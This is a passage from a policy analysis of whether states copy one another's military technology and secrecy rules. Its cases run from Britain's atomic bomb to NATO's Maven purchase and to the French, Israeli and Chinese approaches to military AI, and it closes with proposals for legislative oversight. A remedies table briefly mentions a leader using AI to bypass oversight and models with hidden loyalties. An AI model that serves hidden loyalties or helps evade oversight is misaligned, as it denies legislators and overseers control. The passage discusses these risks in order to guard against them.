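All four require governments to respond to one another. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of this research, reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence. States that hide similar weapons may instead be responding to similar threats, just as people who open their umbrellas at the same moment are usually responding to the rain rather than to each other.

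Researchers can sometimes tell whether governments were influenced by other countries or acted only for domestic reasons. *The Globalization of Liberalization* studied when countries changed their exchange-rate systems and their controls on international payments and capital. Domestic causes alone could not explain the timing, as governments also responded to economic competition and to the policies of culturally similar countries. But financial rules are public, so researchers can compare dates across many countries. Nobody outside government can do this with classified military rules.

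A government may also want to copy a military innovation but be unable to. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a government needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. (Horowitz was later responsible for autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon.) This argument, usually called adoption-capacity theory, implies that an expensive weapon that fits existing routines will spread mainly among rich states, while a cheap but disruptive one favours flexible organisations. States that can't afford an innovation may rely on an ally instead.

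Organisational capacity is hard to measure. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a measure of its flexibility. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. The theory also explains less about who wants to adopt an innovation than about who can.

AI systems and the rules around them could spread at different speeds. A targeting system needs money, live data and trained staff, while a rule that keeps the system secret costs almost nothing and requires little reorganisation, so many more governments could adopt the rule.

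### The British bomb

American, British and Canadian scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Afterwards Congress debated who should control the technology. It rejected a bill backed by the Army because it gave the military too much power, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman signed the bill's replacement, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. The act prohibited sharing nuclear information, even with close allies.

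On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers under Clement Attlee decided to develop a bomb. The decision was partly a direct response to the Act, but *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by British government historians, describes how Attlee had pressed Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and got little but soothing replies. In November 1946 Attlee wrote that Britain could get on without the Americans and "if necessary, will do so". American officials argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure, but ministers went ahead.

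Britain intended to build the bomb before the Act was passed, though. In November 1945 Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. A British Academy study of Britain's nuclear motives over the years lists a seat at the top table, influence with Washington and a contribution to Western deterrence. It finds almost no sign of a belief that a great nation should trust nobody else. Britain would have had most of these motives without the Act, so the Act probably affected how Britain built the bomb more than whether it did. In October 1952, the year of the first British test, the prime minister was still telling the Commons that the Act prevented full technical cooperation (Hansard, 1952).

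Britain copied American bomb technology. William Penney, who led the project, began in June 1947 by describing the American implosion bomb, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. British secrecy was also strict, and the public heard nothing until an oblique reference in Parliament on 12 May 1948. But a similar level of secrecy is weak evidence that Britain copied its secrecy from the United States, because ministers had their own reasons to hide the project. They were defying their closest ally, knew that the Soviet Union was interested in the bomb, and could not afford the project. The historians write that it was "no coincidence" that spending ministers missed the meeting.

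### Drones and the strike in Syria

By 2015 the United States and Israel both had policies of killing selected terrorism suspects outside areas of armed conflict. On 21 August that year a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, near Raqqa in Syria. The House of Commons had authorised force against Islamic State in Iraq but not in Syria. On 7 September the prime minister, David Cameron, told MPs that the strike was "a new departure". He called it self-defence, saying that Khan was directing plots in Britain and that nobody could arrest him.

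Chesney (2015) wrote the same day in *A British Anwar al-Awlaki Scenario?* that this looked very much like the American theory of self-defence. That theory allows force against someone who is actively plotting attacks and can't feasibly be captured, even if nobody can reliably predict when the next attack will come.

But Britain also told the United Nations that day that it had acted in defence of Iraq, which suggested no new departure. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2016) examined this contradiction in *The Government’s policy on the use of drones for targeted killing*. It accepted that the strike was part of the existing war, but also found that the government was willing to kill suspects outside any war as a last resort. A state's inconsistent practice may carry less weight as evidence of customary law, so the strike was at first a rather poor legal precedent.

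Britain gave a fuller legal explanation on 11 January 2017. The traditional test for using force before an attack comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. It required a threat that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Wright, in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, instead adopted five factors that Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former Foreign Office legal adviser, had published in 2012:

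- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would probably do
- whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others

Under this approach, an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will happen. Wright added that the US State Department's legal adviser had endorsed the same approach in April 2016.

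Three months later, Australia's attorney-general adopted the five factors too. Brandis (2017), in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, cited Wright's speech, agreed with it and quoted four sentences from it, which is strong evidence of borrowing. The United States endorsed the factors before the British and Australian speeches, but it was not their obvious source, because a British lawyer wrote them after discussions among officials from several countries. Influence seems to have run in several directions among allies.

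Britain also rejected part of the American position. The United States considered itself in a global armed conflict with Islamic State, but British ministers recognised one only in Iraq and Syria. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* nevertheless criticised Wright's speech for aligning Britain with the United States. Wright maintained that the British view was long-standing. Britain had, however, adopted American technology in its Reaper drones and their Hellfire missiles.

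The best evidence of a developing legal rule is in public letters. Brandis lists the letters that governments sent to the UN Security Council about using force in Syria. The United States sent its letter in September 2014, and Canada, Turkey, Britain and Australia followed within a year. All five invoked self-defence against attacks or threatened attacks by Islamic State. Because other governments could read these letters and object, the letters could help form customary international law in a way that an unacknowledged strike could not.

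Precedents can also be vague enough for other states to interpret broadly. The committee warned that if Britain seemed selective about its international obligations, other states would use this to excuse their own conduct. It asked the government to explain what law applied to strikes outside armed conflict. The government declined because the question was "hypothetical", as Statewatch's *UK: Armed drones* reports. A state that wanted to carry out similar strikes could therefore cite Britain's example while finding few clearly stated limits in it.

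### Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware lets a government secretly collect information from someone's phone. The vendor finds the software flaws and writes the code, so the buyer doesn't have to. Adoption-capacity theory would predict rapid spread, since the buyer needs some money but little reorganisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) counted at least 65 governments in a public database of the trade. Britain, by comparison, needed its own scientists, a nuclear plant and more than five years to test a bomb.

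No single state is the obvious first mover in commercial spyware. Israel is home to NSO Group, the best-known vendor, but the Carnegie Endowment says that other democracies, including the United States, also tacitly supported spyware sales by approving export licences. Some of the buyers were democracies too, and *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) describes democratic governments as some of the worst offenders.

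By buying the technology, governments copied a capability without having to cite another state's use of it as precedent. Their own use was usually secret, so it contributed nothing to customary international law until other governments found out. A government's decision to approve an export counts as state practice, though the vendor's conduct does not. An export licence could also reassure a buyer that the seller's government saw no serious problem.

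The United States later tried to set an example against spyware. It put spyware vendors on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, imposed sanctions and urged other countries to act. Yet the Atlantic Council found that American investors, despite their government's policy, put so much more money into spyware in 2024 that the United States became the largest investor in its sample, ahead of Italy, Israel and the United Kingdom. This made the American example less convincing, though the figures don't show how foreign governments responded, because they measure investment in spyware rather than its use.

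### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power and security, would say that precedents give states excuses for their actions but don't cause them. In their view, a government that fears a rival will build whatever weapons it can and keep them secret where necessary. If it needs a justification, it will cite a convenient example, or its lawyers will write a new argument if none exists. *Pragmatism and Principle*, an article on intelligence agencies and international law, describes the view that states "will not tarry over legal formalism" when their supreme security interests are at stake.

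The cases give this view a lot of support. Before Congress passed the McMahon Act, British politicians already assumed there would be a British bomb. Ministers approved one they could not afford. Australia had told the Security Council about its operations in Syria 19 months before Brandis borrowed Wright's words, so those words can't have caused the operations. Governments that bought spyware already had people they wanted to watch.

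If realists are right, American restraint could harm the country's security without changing how other states behave. An enemy could find weaknesses in American targeting software if Washington published its error rates to set a good example, and still keep its own programme secret. Publication might still improve accountability at home.

*Pragmatism and Principle* argues that realpolitik is an unappealing justification for destabilising covert operations when many states can carry them out, because all of those states can use the same justification. This is a good reason to want rules, but it doesn't show that states follow rules or copy one another.

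Security explains why a state wants a capability better than it explains how the state organises and justifies it. Britain and the United States faced the same enemy in Islamic State, yet Britain rejected the idea of a global war, and the threat did not require Australia to adopt the same five factors as Britain. Wright said that shared legal tests also make it easier for allies to work together, which gives a government a security reason to copy them. The realist objection is therefore strongest when rivals are deciding whether to build a weapon, and weaker when allies are deciding what rules should govern it.

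### A test for claims of precedent

Someone who says that one state set a precedent for another should be able to answer four questions.

The leading state's practice can be a precedent for another state only if it came before that state formed its intention to act. That intention may form well before the formal decision. Britain's bomb project came after the McMahon Act if dated from January 1947, but before it if dated from November 1945.

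When a state cites another state's earlier practice, the citation shows that its officials knew about the example and thought it worth mentioning. They may still have used it only to defend a decision they had already made. When a programme is secret, the lack of a citation is weak evidence that the earlier example had no influence.

**Did it borrow text or technology?** Identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, but both states may have copied a third source, as Britain and Australia did with Bethlehem's factors. Borrowed technology shows where a state got a capability, but not that it also adopted the supplier's rules.

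The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is what the later state would have done anyway. To take invented numbers, suppose that 70 out of 100 states adopt a practice after the leading state does. If 60 would have done so anyway, the leading state's example accounts for 10 of the 70 adoptions. If only 20 would have, it accounts for 50. An outsider who sees only the 70 adoptions can't tell these cases apart.

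| | Britain's bomb | Britain's strike in Syria | Australia's legal position | Spyware buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state first? | Yes for the weapon, no for the secrecy law | Yes | Yes, after American and British statements | No single leader |
| Citation? | Not as a model | American support, cited in 2017 | Yes, of Britain | Little in public |
| Borrowing? | American bomb design | American drones, shared legal factors | The same factors and a quoted passage | The software itself |
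| Anyway? | Very probably | Possibly, given the plots | The operations yes, the wording no | The spying often, but by cruder means |

Older documents can help with the last question, as Churchill's remark does for the bomb. Researchers can also look for states that faced the same threat but had few ties to the leading state. If those states adopted the practice at about the same time, the threat is probably the better explanation. A change of course by the leading state also helps, because governments that were following its example should be more likely to change too, while those with their own reasons should carry on.

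## Have other countries adopted the same arrangements?

The United States controls national security AI through several arrangements: one company's platform for most users, contracts awarded without competition, an "all lawful uses" clause, the threat of a ban for suppliers that refuse the clause, and secrecy about most of the results. A foreign government could adopt any of these without the others. So far, other countries have adopted the software much more widely than the rules.

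### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) from NCIA, the agency that buys and runs the alliance's communications and software. The system was for Allied Command Operations, which plans and commands NATO's military operations. DefenseScoop reported that the purchase took six months from the first outline of requirements, and that NATO called it one of the fastest in its history. By August the software was in use across the command. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes staff in Norway learning to use it in the alliance's largest exercises.

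NATO did not initially disclose the price of its Maven system, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a later summary of a Euronews report, puts the price at €480 million and reports that the system reached full operating capability in June 2026 and that France and Germany opted out.

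NATO bought the arrangement the US military already had, with the same product from the same company under the same name, Maven. It is less clear what NATO would have done otherwise. It needed a way to combine data from many national forces, and its top commander, the US general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything else as flexible, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But NATO's top commander has always been an American officer, who is likely to know the American system best.

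The purchase did not bring American oversight with it. NATO's member governments supervise NCIA through committees, and the alliance has its own auditors, but no legislature has power over it. The national legislators in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly can ask questions and make recommendations but can't demand documents. A Danish member of parliament who wanted Maven's error rates would have to ask her own defence minister, who might not have them or might not be free to release NATO secrets. This gap comes from how NATO works, so it would exist with a European supplier too.

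### Britain's agreements with Palantir

On 18 September 2025 Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, signed a partnership with Palantir. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. Some of the software would speed up the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The government promised its data would remain "sovereign".

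The government argued for the technology by saying it was already proving effective in Ukraine, which is closer to learning from results than to imitating the United States. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, not the government, pointed out in the same announcement that the US and NATO used it extensively.

Three months later the UK Ministry of Defence announced in a transparency notice, *UK5* (2025), that it would award Palantir's next contract without competition. According to the notice, only Palantir could license the software that the ministry already used. A new supplier would have to rebuild the system, get it approved again for secret material and retrain the staff, which would disrupt current operations. The two sides signed on 30 December, and the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) gives the value as £240.6 million for the three years from April 2026.

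American officials gave much the same reason for a Maven order, but British officials could have reached it on their own, because lock-in has the same effect in any country. They also relied on a British statute, the Procurement Act 2023.

Part of the British reasoning does depend on other countries. The ministry wrote that changing supplier would damage its ability to work with NATO and other allies, some of which also use Palantir. Each ally that adopts the software therefore makes it harder for the next one to choose something else. States influence each other in this way even if no government admires or cites American policy.

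The ministry will report on the contract every three months. The published measures are the platform's availability, technical support, progress on individual programmes, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None of them measures how often the software is wrong. The programme requirements might cover accuracy, but the ministry hasn't published them. Anyone can ask for a redacted copy of the contract once 90 days have passed since the award, which was around the end of March 2026.

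Palantir has also helped to shape British buying rules. For *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) used freedom of information requests to get the records of a council where ministers meet defence suppliers. In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other members how it could buy software faster. Palantir led the review and presented 35 recommendations in February. They included giving officials fewer chances to veto a deal and allowing "proven contracts" to be expanded without a new competition. By May the ministry had rejected only one recommendation outright and reported "significant progress" on the rest of the work.

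The review can't explain the £240.6 million contract, because the ministry had signed it about two months earlier. Any established supplier would also benefit from such rules, whatever the Pentagon did. But the episode suggests that similar rules could spread through a shared supplier without one government copying another.

Britain has at least debated this openly. In June 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness" and denied that lock-in is inevitable (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). But the committee's most specific demand concerned a health service contract, and ministers don't have to follow its advice.

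### France and Mistral

France chose a domestic supplier and started early. According to Airbus (2025), its armed forces ministry created AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, in May 2024 so that France could master the technology and avoid depending on other nations. The agency had many projects to coordinate, since the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *L’IA enjeux de défense* counts more than 400 uses of AI across the ministry, from ideas to systems already in the field.

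AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral, the Paris AI developer, in March 2025, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December (Army Recognition, *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*). It covers the armed services and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). The price is undisclosed. Mistral's products can run on a customer's own computers, so the ministry could keep using a model even if the company wanted to withdraw it.

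Army Recognition expects the army to use the models mostly for staff work such as translating manuals and summarising reports. But the partnership may extend beyond staff work, since Mistral (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems among its research with AMIAD.

AMIAD and Mistral signed their memorandum four months before the Pentagon gave contracts to four frontier developers, so France can't have been copying those contracts. They signed their framework agreement ten weeks before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so it can't have been a response to that either. France was reacting more broadly to the United States, because it didn't want to depend on it as a supplier.

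AMIAD supervises the agreement and is also responsible for getting AI into use. This oversight is weak because the agency has little reason to publicise failures in a programme it exists to promote. France does have more than one supplier. Airbus won a separate contract worth up to €50 million to put AI into weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems. Arcadia, France's counterpart to Maven, is also meant to include several companies. The deputy head of the procurement agency told Reuters that the agency hopes to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027.

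### "All lawful uses" and supplier bans abroad

No allied government is publicly known to have copied Hegseth's order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". But one could have done so without the public knowing, because such a clause would appear in contracts, and most of them are secret. Britain's published notices contain nothing like it, but they are only summaries. NATO and France have published even less.

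No other country is known to have copied the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, either. Several European governments have turned away from Palantir, but they did so because they fear that an American company or the US government could restrict them, whereas the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting what the government could do.

By July 2026 the French and German intelligence services had dropped Palantir for ChapsVision, a French company, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). Palantir is not on the German armed forces' shortlist for a data platform, according to a person familiar with it whom Reuters quoted in November. That person said the candidates couldn't match Palantir but expected them to meet about 80% of the need within a year. The Dutch use some Palantir software and want a European alternative within two years. The Swiss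 army turned the company down five times, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*.

These decisions cost Palantir particular sales. They don't try to cut it off from its other customers, as Hegseth did with Anthropic.

Some politicians would like Britain to follow European examples. In November the Labour MP Clive Lewis asked the Foreign Office for its view of decisions by France, Switzerland and the German army to leave or exclude Palantir on national security grounds. The minister replied that his department had no contracts with the company and would decide any exclusion case by case under the 2023 Act (UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026)).

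### Israel's terms for cloud companies

The closest known parallel to the American clause predates it and comes from Israel, which in 2021 chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms. Israeli officials reportedly worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to pull out. Google has said the contract is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence.

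The Nimbus terms came almost five years before Hegseth's order, so Israel did not copy it, and there is no public evidence that Hegseth copied Israel. Both governments depended on commercial suppliers whose staff had protested, and both wanted to remove the suppliers' power to refuse. Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, kept that power and used it against Unit 8200.

Israel also builds targeting software itself. In 2024 +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Because Israel built Lavender itself, no outside company could have refused to supply it. But owning the software didn't make its use more open, since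 the public learned of it from journalists' sources.

### Military exemptions in European law

Europe's general AI laws leave out military use, and did so before the American decisions of 2026. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company operates them. Mistral, for example, has to follow the Act when it sells an assistant to a bank, but not when it adapts a system solely for the armed forces. If the police later used that system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply because the system's use would no longer be exclusively military.

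The EU made this exemption because its treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments would have objected to the EU regulating their armies and spies. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments added defence and national security to the exemption in December 2022.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions.

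Both texts predate the decisions that the United States made in 2026, but earlier American policy may have influenced them. In December 2020, four months before the Commission's draft, a US executive order exempted defence and national security systems from its principles for federal use of AI. The United States also took part in negotiating the convention. But the Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence since 1949, so the exclusion need not have been borrowed from the United States.

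AI systems exempt from an AI law are still subject to the laws of war, national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. European citizens can take some surveillance cases to a court outside their own country, which Americans can't. But the exemptions remove the AI Act's routine duties, such as keeping logs and documenting how a high-risk system works, which create the records an inspector or judge would want.

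### China's military suppliers

China is the hardest country to study, but it is the subject of one of the best sources on any country's military AI purchases. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices using keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of contracts as AI-related, including those for drones, language models, simulators and logistics systems.

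The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The study looked closely at the 338 that won at least two and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed contract value | Share of the three groups' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% |
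| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but these averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. The biggest individual winners were established Chinese defence suppliers, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and the state electronics group CETC with 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

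Newer companies seem able to compete. They won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises. However, each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so many losing bids are missing from the data. Sichuan Tengden, a private company, has sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which only state firms used to do.

Measured by contract counts, the Chinese supplier base looks similar to the American one. About 89% of the Chinese winners got only one or two contracts, close to the 87% that Dawson and colleagues found among US federal AI vendors. The largest Chinese winner had about 3% of the contracts. The effective number of suppliers is always at least 1 divided by the largest share, which here gives a minimum of 31. Measured by value, the number would probably be lower, since 40 state-owned groups took about 45% of the money disclosed.

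The comparison is rough, because the American data include civilian agencies and count contracts differently. A bigger problem is that little Chinese spending is public. The disclosed values total $535.5 million over two years, and more than a quarter of the notices give no value. Palantir alone earned $903 million from US defence in 2025. The most important Chinese contracts are probably classified, and they could be spread across many companies or all belong to CETC.

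The notices also can't show how many frontier models the PLA uses. It may have more choice than its disclosed contracts suggest, because several Chinese developers release open-weight models. Like the Pentagon, China's military probably has many small suppliers and a few large ones, but its large suppliers are state-owned.

There is some direct evidence that China learned from the United States. McFaul and colleagues write that officials under Hu Jintao, who launched the policy of "military-civil fusion" in 2007, studied how other countries, including the United States, combined civilian and military technology. But Deng Xiaoping began linking the two sectors in 1978, and Xi Jinping's stated aim is to match and then surpass American forces. A government with that aim would probably have turned to its civilian AI companies anyway. The evidence is also limited to how China uses industry and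 doesn't show where its secrecy came from.

### What party control means for accountability

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and Xi heads the commission that commands them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that companies' interests don't always match the state's, but that the party is clearly in charge. He counts the stability of the relationship between companies and the party among China's advantages.

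Party control makes subordinates answer to their superiors, sometimes brutally. Party investigators can seize files and end careers. In 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, including one who had earlier run weapons procurement. A Chinese general who covered up a defective AI system might well have more to fear than an American general who did the same.

Accountability has to reach the people who give the orders, and in China it does not reach the top leaders. China has no independent court, opposition party or free press that could make Xi explain how the PLA uses AI. The party's investigators work for the leadership they would have to investigate. American policy under NSPM-11 also relies heavily on the chain of command, but a federal judge could rule against the president and the defence secretary, and journalists could sue for the release of contracts.

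A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support national intelligence work. A Chinese developer that wanted Anthropic's two limits could perhaps delay or bargain in private, but it could not expect to fight the ministry in open court, so the public would probably never hear of the disagreement.

### Sorting the cases

The four questions about precedent produce different answers in each case, and none of them points to a straightforward copy of American rules.

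| Case | United States first? | Did officials cite it? | What was borrowed? | Likely anyway? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven | Yes | By product name | The whole system | A similar system, perhaps | Bought |
| Britain's Palantir contract | Yes, for the software | Compatibility with allies | Software, not legal text | The no-bid award, once locked in | Bought |
| France's work with Mistral | For the technology, not the agency's aims | As a dependence to avoid | Nothing known | Probably | Reaction |
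| European exemptions | A similar exemption in 2020 | Not as a model | Nothing known | Very probably | Independent |
| China's use of civilian firms | Partly | Officials studied US practice | Some ideas about coordination | Probably | Mostly independent |
| Israel's limits on suppliers | No | No | Nothing known | Yes | Independent |
| German and Dutch moves away from Palantir | No | As a dependence to avoid | The idea of a common platform | Unlikely if trust had held | Reaction |

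The column on citations deserves the least trust, since so many of the contracts are secret.

### The fear of being cut off

A military that relies on a foreign supplier can lose access in the middle of a war. In October 2026, Ukraine accused Washington of slowing Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments. Fox and Lion reports that Elon Musk said the US military set the limits, while President Trump said he had not set them. Customers may worry almost as much about not knowing who set the limits as about the limits themselves. In November, Ukraine reported further disruption to SpaceX's services along the entire front.

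US restrictions on AI have also alarmed other governments. In June Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models for several weeks. Earlier, in January 2025, the Biden administration had proposed dividing the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. Only 18 countries got more or less free access, while most others faced caps (Frazier 2025, *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*). The Trump administration withdrew that rule, but governments had learned that even friendly countries could end up in the second tier.

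Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, tried to calm such fears by telling Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. That may be true of the copy running today, but software used in a war needs repairs, security fixes and new features, and without them the system would get steadily worse. Karp has been less conciliatory, although Palantir has a large European business to protect. On 27 November he told European journalists that the people in charge of the continent's innovation policy were either incompetent or unwilling to make hard decisions, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

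Governments respond differently to the fear of dependence. Poland signed for Maven about three days after Karp's remarks became news, and a country next to a war may worry more about a weak army than about an unreliable supplier. Russia has had less choice, because Western sanctions have cut it off from most advanced chips since 2022. Frazier writes that the policy debate in India, Japan and Canada has also moved towards domestic control.

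Frazier expects other countries to follow America's lead in wanting complete control over their own AI. Fear fits the European evidence better than imitation does. France created AMIAD under a friendlier American president, and the countries that adopted this aim later talk about losing access, not about American success. If Washington became a dependable supplier again, a government acting out of fear should become less keen on expensive national projects, while one that wanted sovereignty because great powers have it would continue with them.

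### Does sovereign AI spread control?

AI capability probably does spread between states, up to a point. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that high defence spending and cheap, "good enough" models could help smaller countries build competitive industries, though it calls its own scenarios speculative. Segal is more doubtful. He thinks sovereignty may be unattainable for countries other than the United States and China if the best models keep needing enormous computers. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, measured by the performance of its chip clusters, and China had 15%.

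They are partly talking about different things. France can run a useful battlefield platform without training the world's best model, and Germany seems content with 80%. But a French model on French computers still needs advanced chips, which almost certainly come from Nvidia. Frazier calls this weak sovereignty, where trusted foreigners still control part of the supply chain.

The outlook within each country is less hopeful. If ten governments that all buy from one American company each switch to a single domestic company, one company's failure or refusal no longer affects all ten armies. But each government still has only one supplier, and its legislators know no more about error rates than before unless the contract requires that they be told.

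Frazier argues that sovereign AI tends to concentrate control at home because governments send the work through approved institutions with security clearances, and because the cost favours large companies with close ties to the state. A minister who has spent years promoting a national champion may also be slow to admit that its product doesn't work, in which case secrecy would protect the industry as well as the army.

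Domestic suppliers have one advantage for oversight. A French court or parliamentary inquiry can reach a company in Paris much more easily than one in Denver or Washington. A government that owns its system can also keep the logs and let inspectors read the code, though Israel's Lavender shows that it may choose not to.

The European replacements for Maven are at an early stage, and it is not yet clear whether they will reduce governments' dependence on a single company. On 17 July 2026 Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz, the leaders of France and Germany, promised a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, complains that Europe's expertise is too fragmented, which is a good argument for a common platform, as it was for Maven. If the governments own the connections between the parts and several companies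 can supply each part, Europe will not depend on one supplier as the Pentagon does. But if one company ends up owning the backbone, the governments will be just as dependent on a European supplier.

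## What would make secret AI programmes answerable at home and abroad?

Even when a French company builds a targeting system, legislators in Paris won't learn its error rate unless someone forces those who know it to disclose it. Reformers have proposed many ways to compel such disclosure, and each would reduce secrecy, slow the work or cost money.

| Failure | Remedy | Who must act | What it would reveal | Main cost |
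|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress doesn't know which systems exist or go wrong | Reporting law, register of incidents | Congress | Risky systems and their failures, to members in secret | More people know the secrets |
| Nobody independent has measured the errors | Bigger testing office | Pentagon and Congress | Performance in realistic conditions | Slower fielding |
| Suppliers choose what to tell the Pentagon | Compulsory company reports | Congress, then the Pentagon | Thefts, flaws and strange model behaviour | Paperwork, and a file that spies would want |
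| The government can't replace a supplier | Rights to technical data, in-house engineers | Congress and the Pentagon | How the software works, to officials | Years of spending |
| A leader could use AI to bypass everyone else | Shared access, audits, law-following models | Governments and developers | Hidden loyalties | Wrong refusals, slower decisions |
| Rival states misjudge each other | Declarations, incident hotlines | Governments | Intentions and procedures | Possible exposure of weaknesses |

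### A law for high-risk systems

Ashley Deeks, who named the "double black box", wants Congress to pass a framework statute, a single law that sets the rules for a class of executive action. As Patel summarises it, the statute would restrict high-risk national security AI, ban AI in nuclear command and control, create a joint committee on AI, and require the executive to report on its use of AI.

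Deeks borrows the reporting duties from existing laws. A president who orders a covert action must approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Covert action reports stay secret, so this oversight reveals little to an enemy. But the executive can dispute whether a duty applies. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution's 60-day limit, and a future president could similarly argue that a system was not "high-risk".

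Patel mainly objects that these duties suit separate operations, whereas AI may run continuously. If the Pentagon had notified Congress of every target that Maven helped it strike in Iran, it would have sent about 340 notices a day for 38 days. She also asks whether members would need inventories, case studies or simulations to understand what they received.

Congress could instead require reports of changes and totals. An agency would notify the committees when it put a system to a new use, installed a new model or found that errors had exceeded a set level. Inspectors could then check a sample. Suppose 1% of the 13,000 targets in Iran were mistakes. An inspector who examined 300 targets at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, since the chance that the sample contained none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sampling works only if the system keeps logs and the inspector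 can recognise a mistake, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's parameters.

Some of the results could be public, like the redacted opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Patel suggests that Congress require agencies to review the court's important rulings on AI for release, and to tell the judges about a system's training data and error rates when applying for surveillance orders. She also wants agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already publish something similar for some of their systems.

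Targeting is harder to open up in this way because no court establishes the facts about Maven and writes down its reasons, as the surveillance court does in the opinions that later become public. The closest equivalent is the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. Redacted summaries of those reviews would at least show what officials have accepted as "appropriate" human judgment.

Patel also wants Congress to protect the overseers inside agencies by setting minimum staffing levels, tying their budgets to AI spending and letting them report directly to committees. Agencies' chief AI officers currently have to both promote and police AI. Patel considers separating the two jobs, but warns that officials who only police AI might lose touch with operations and be sidelined.

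### Tests and technical skill

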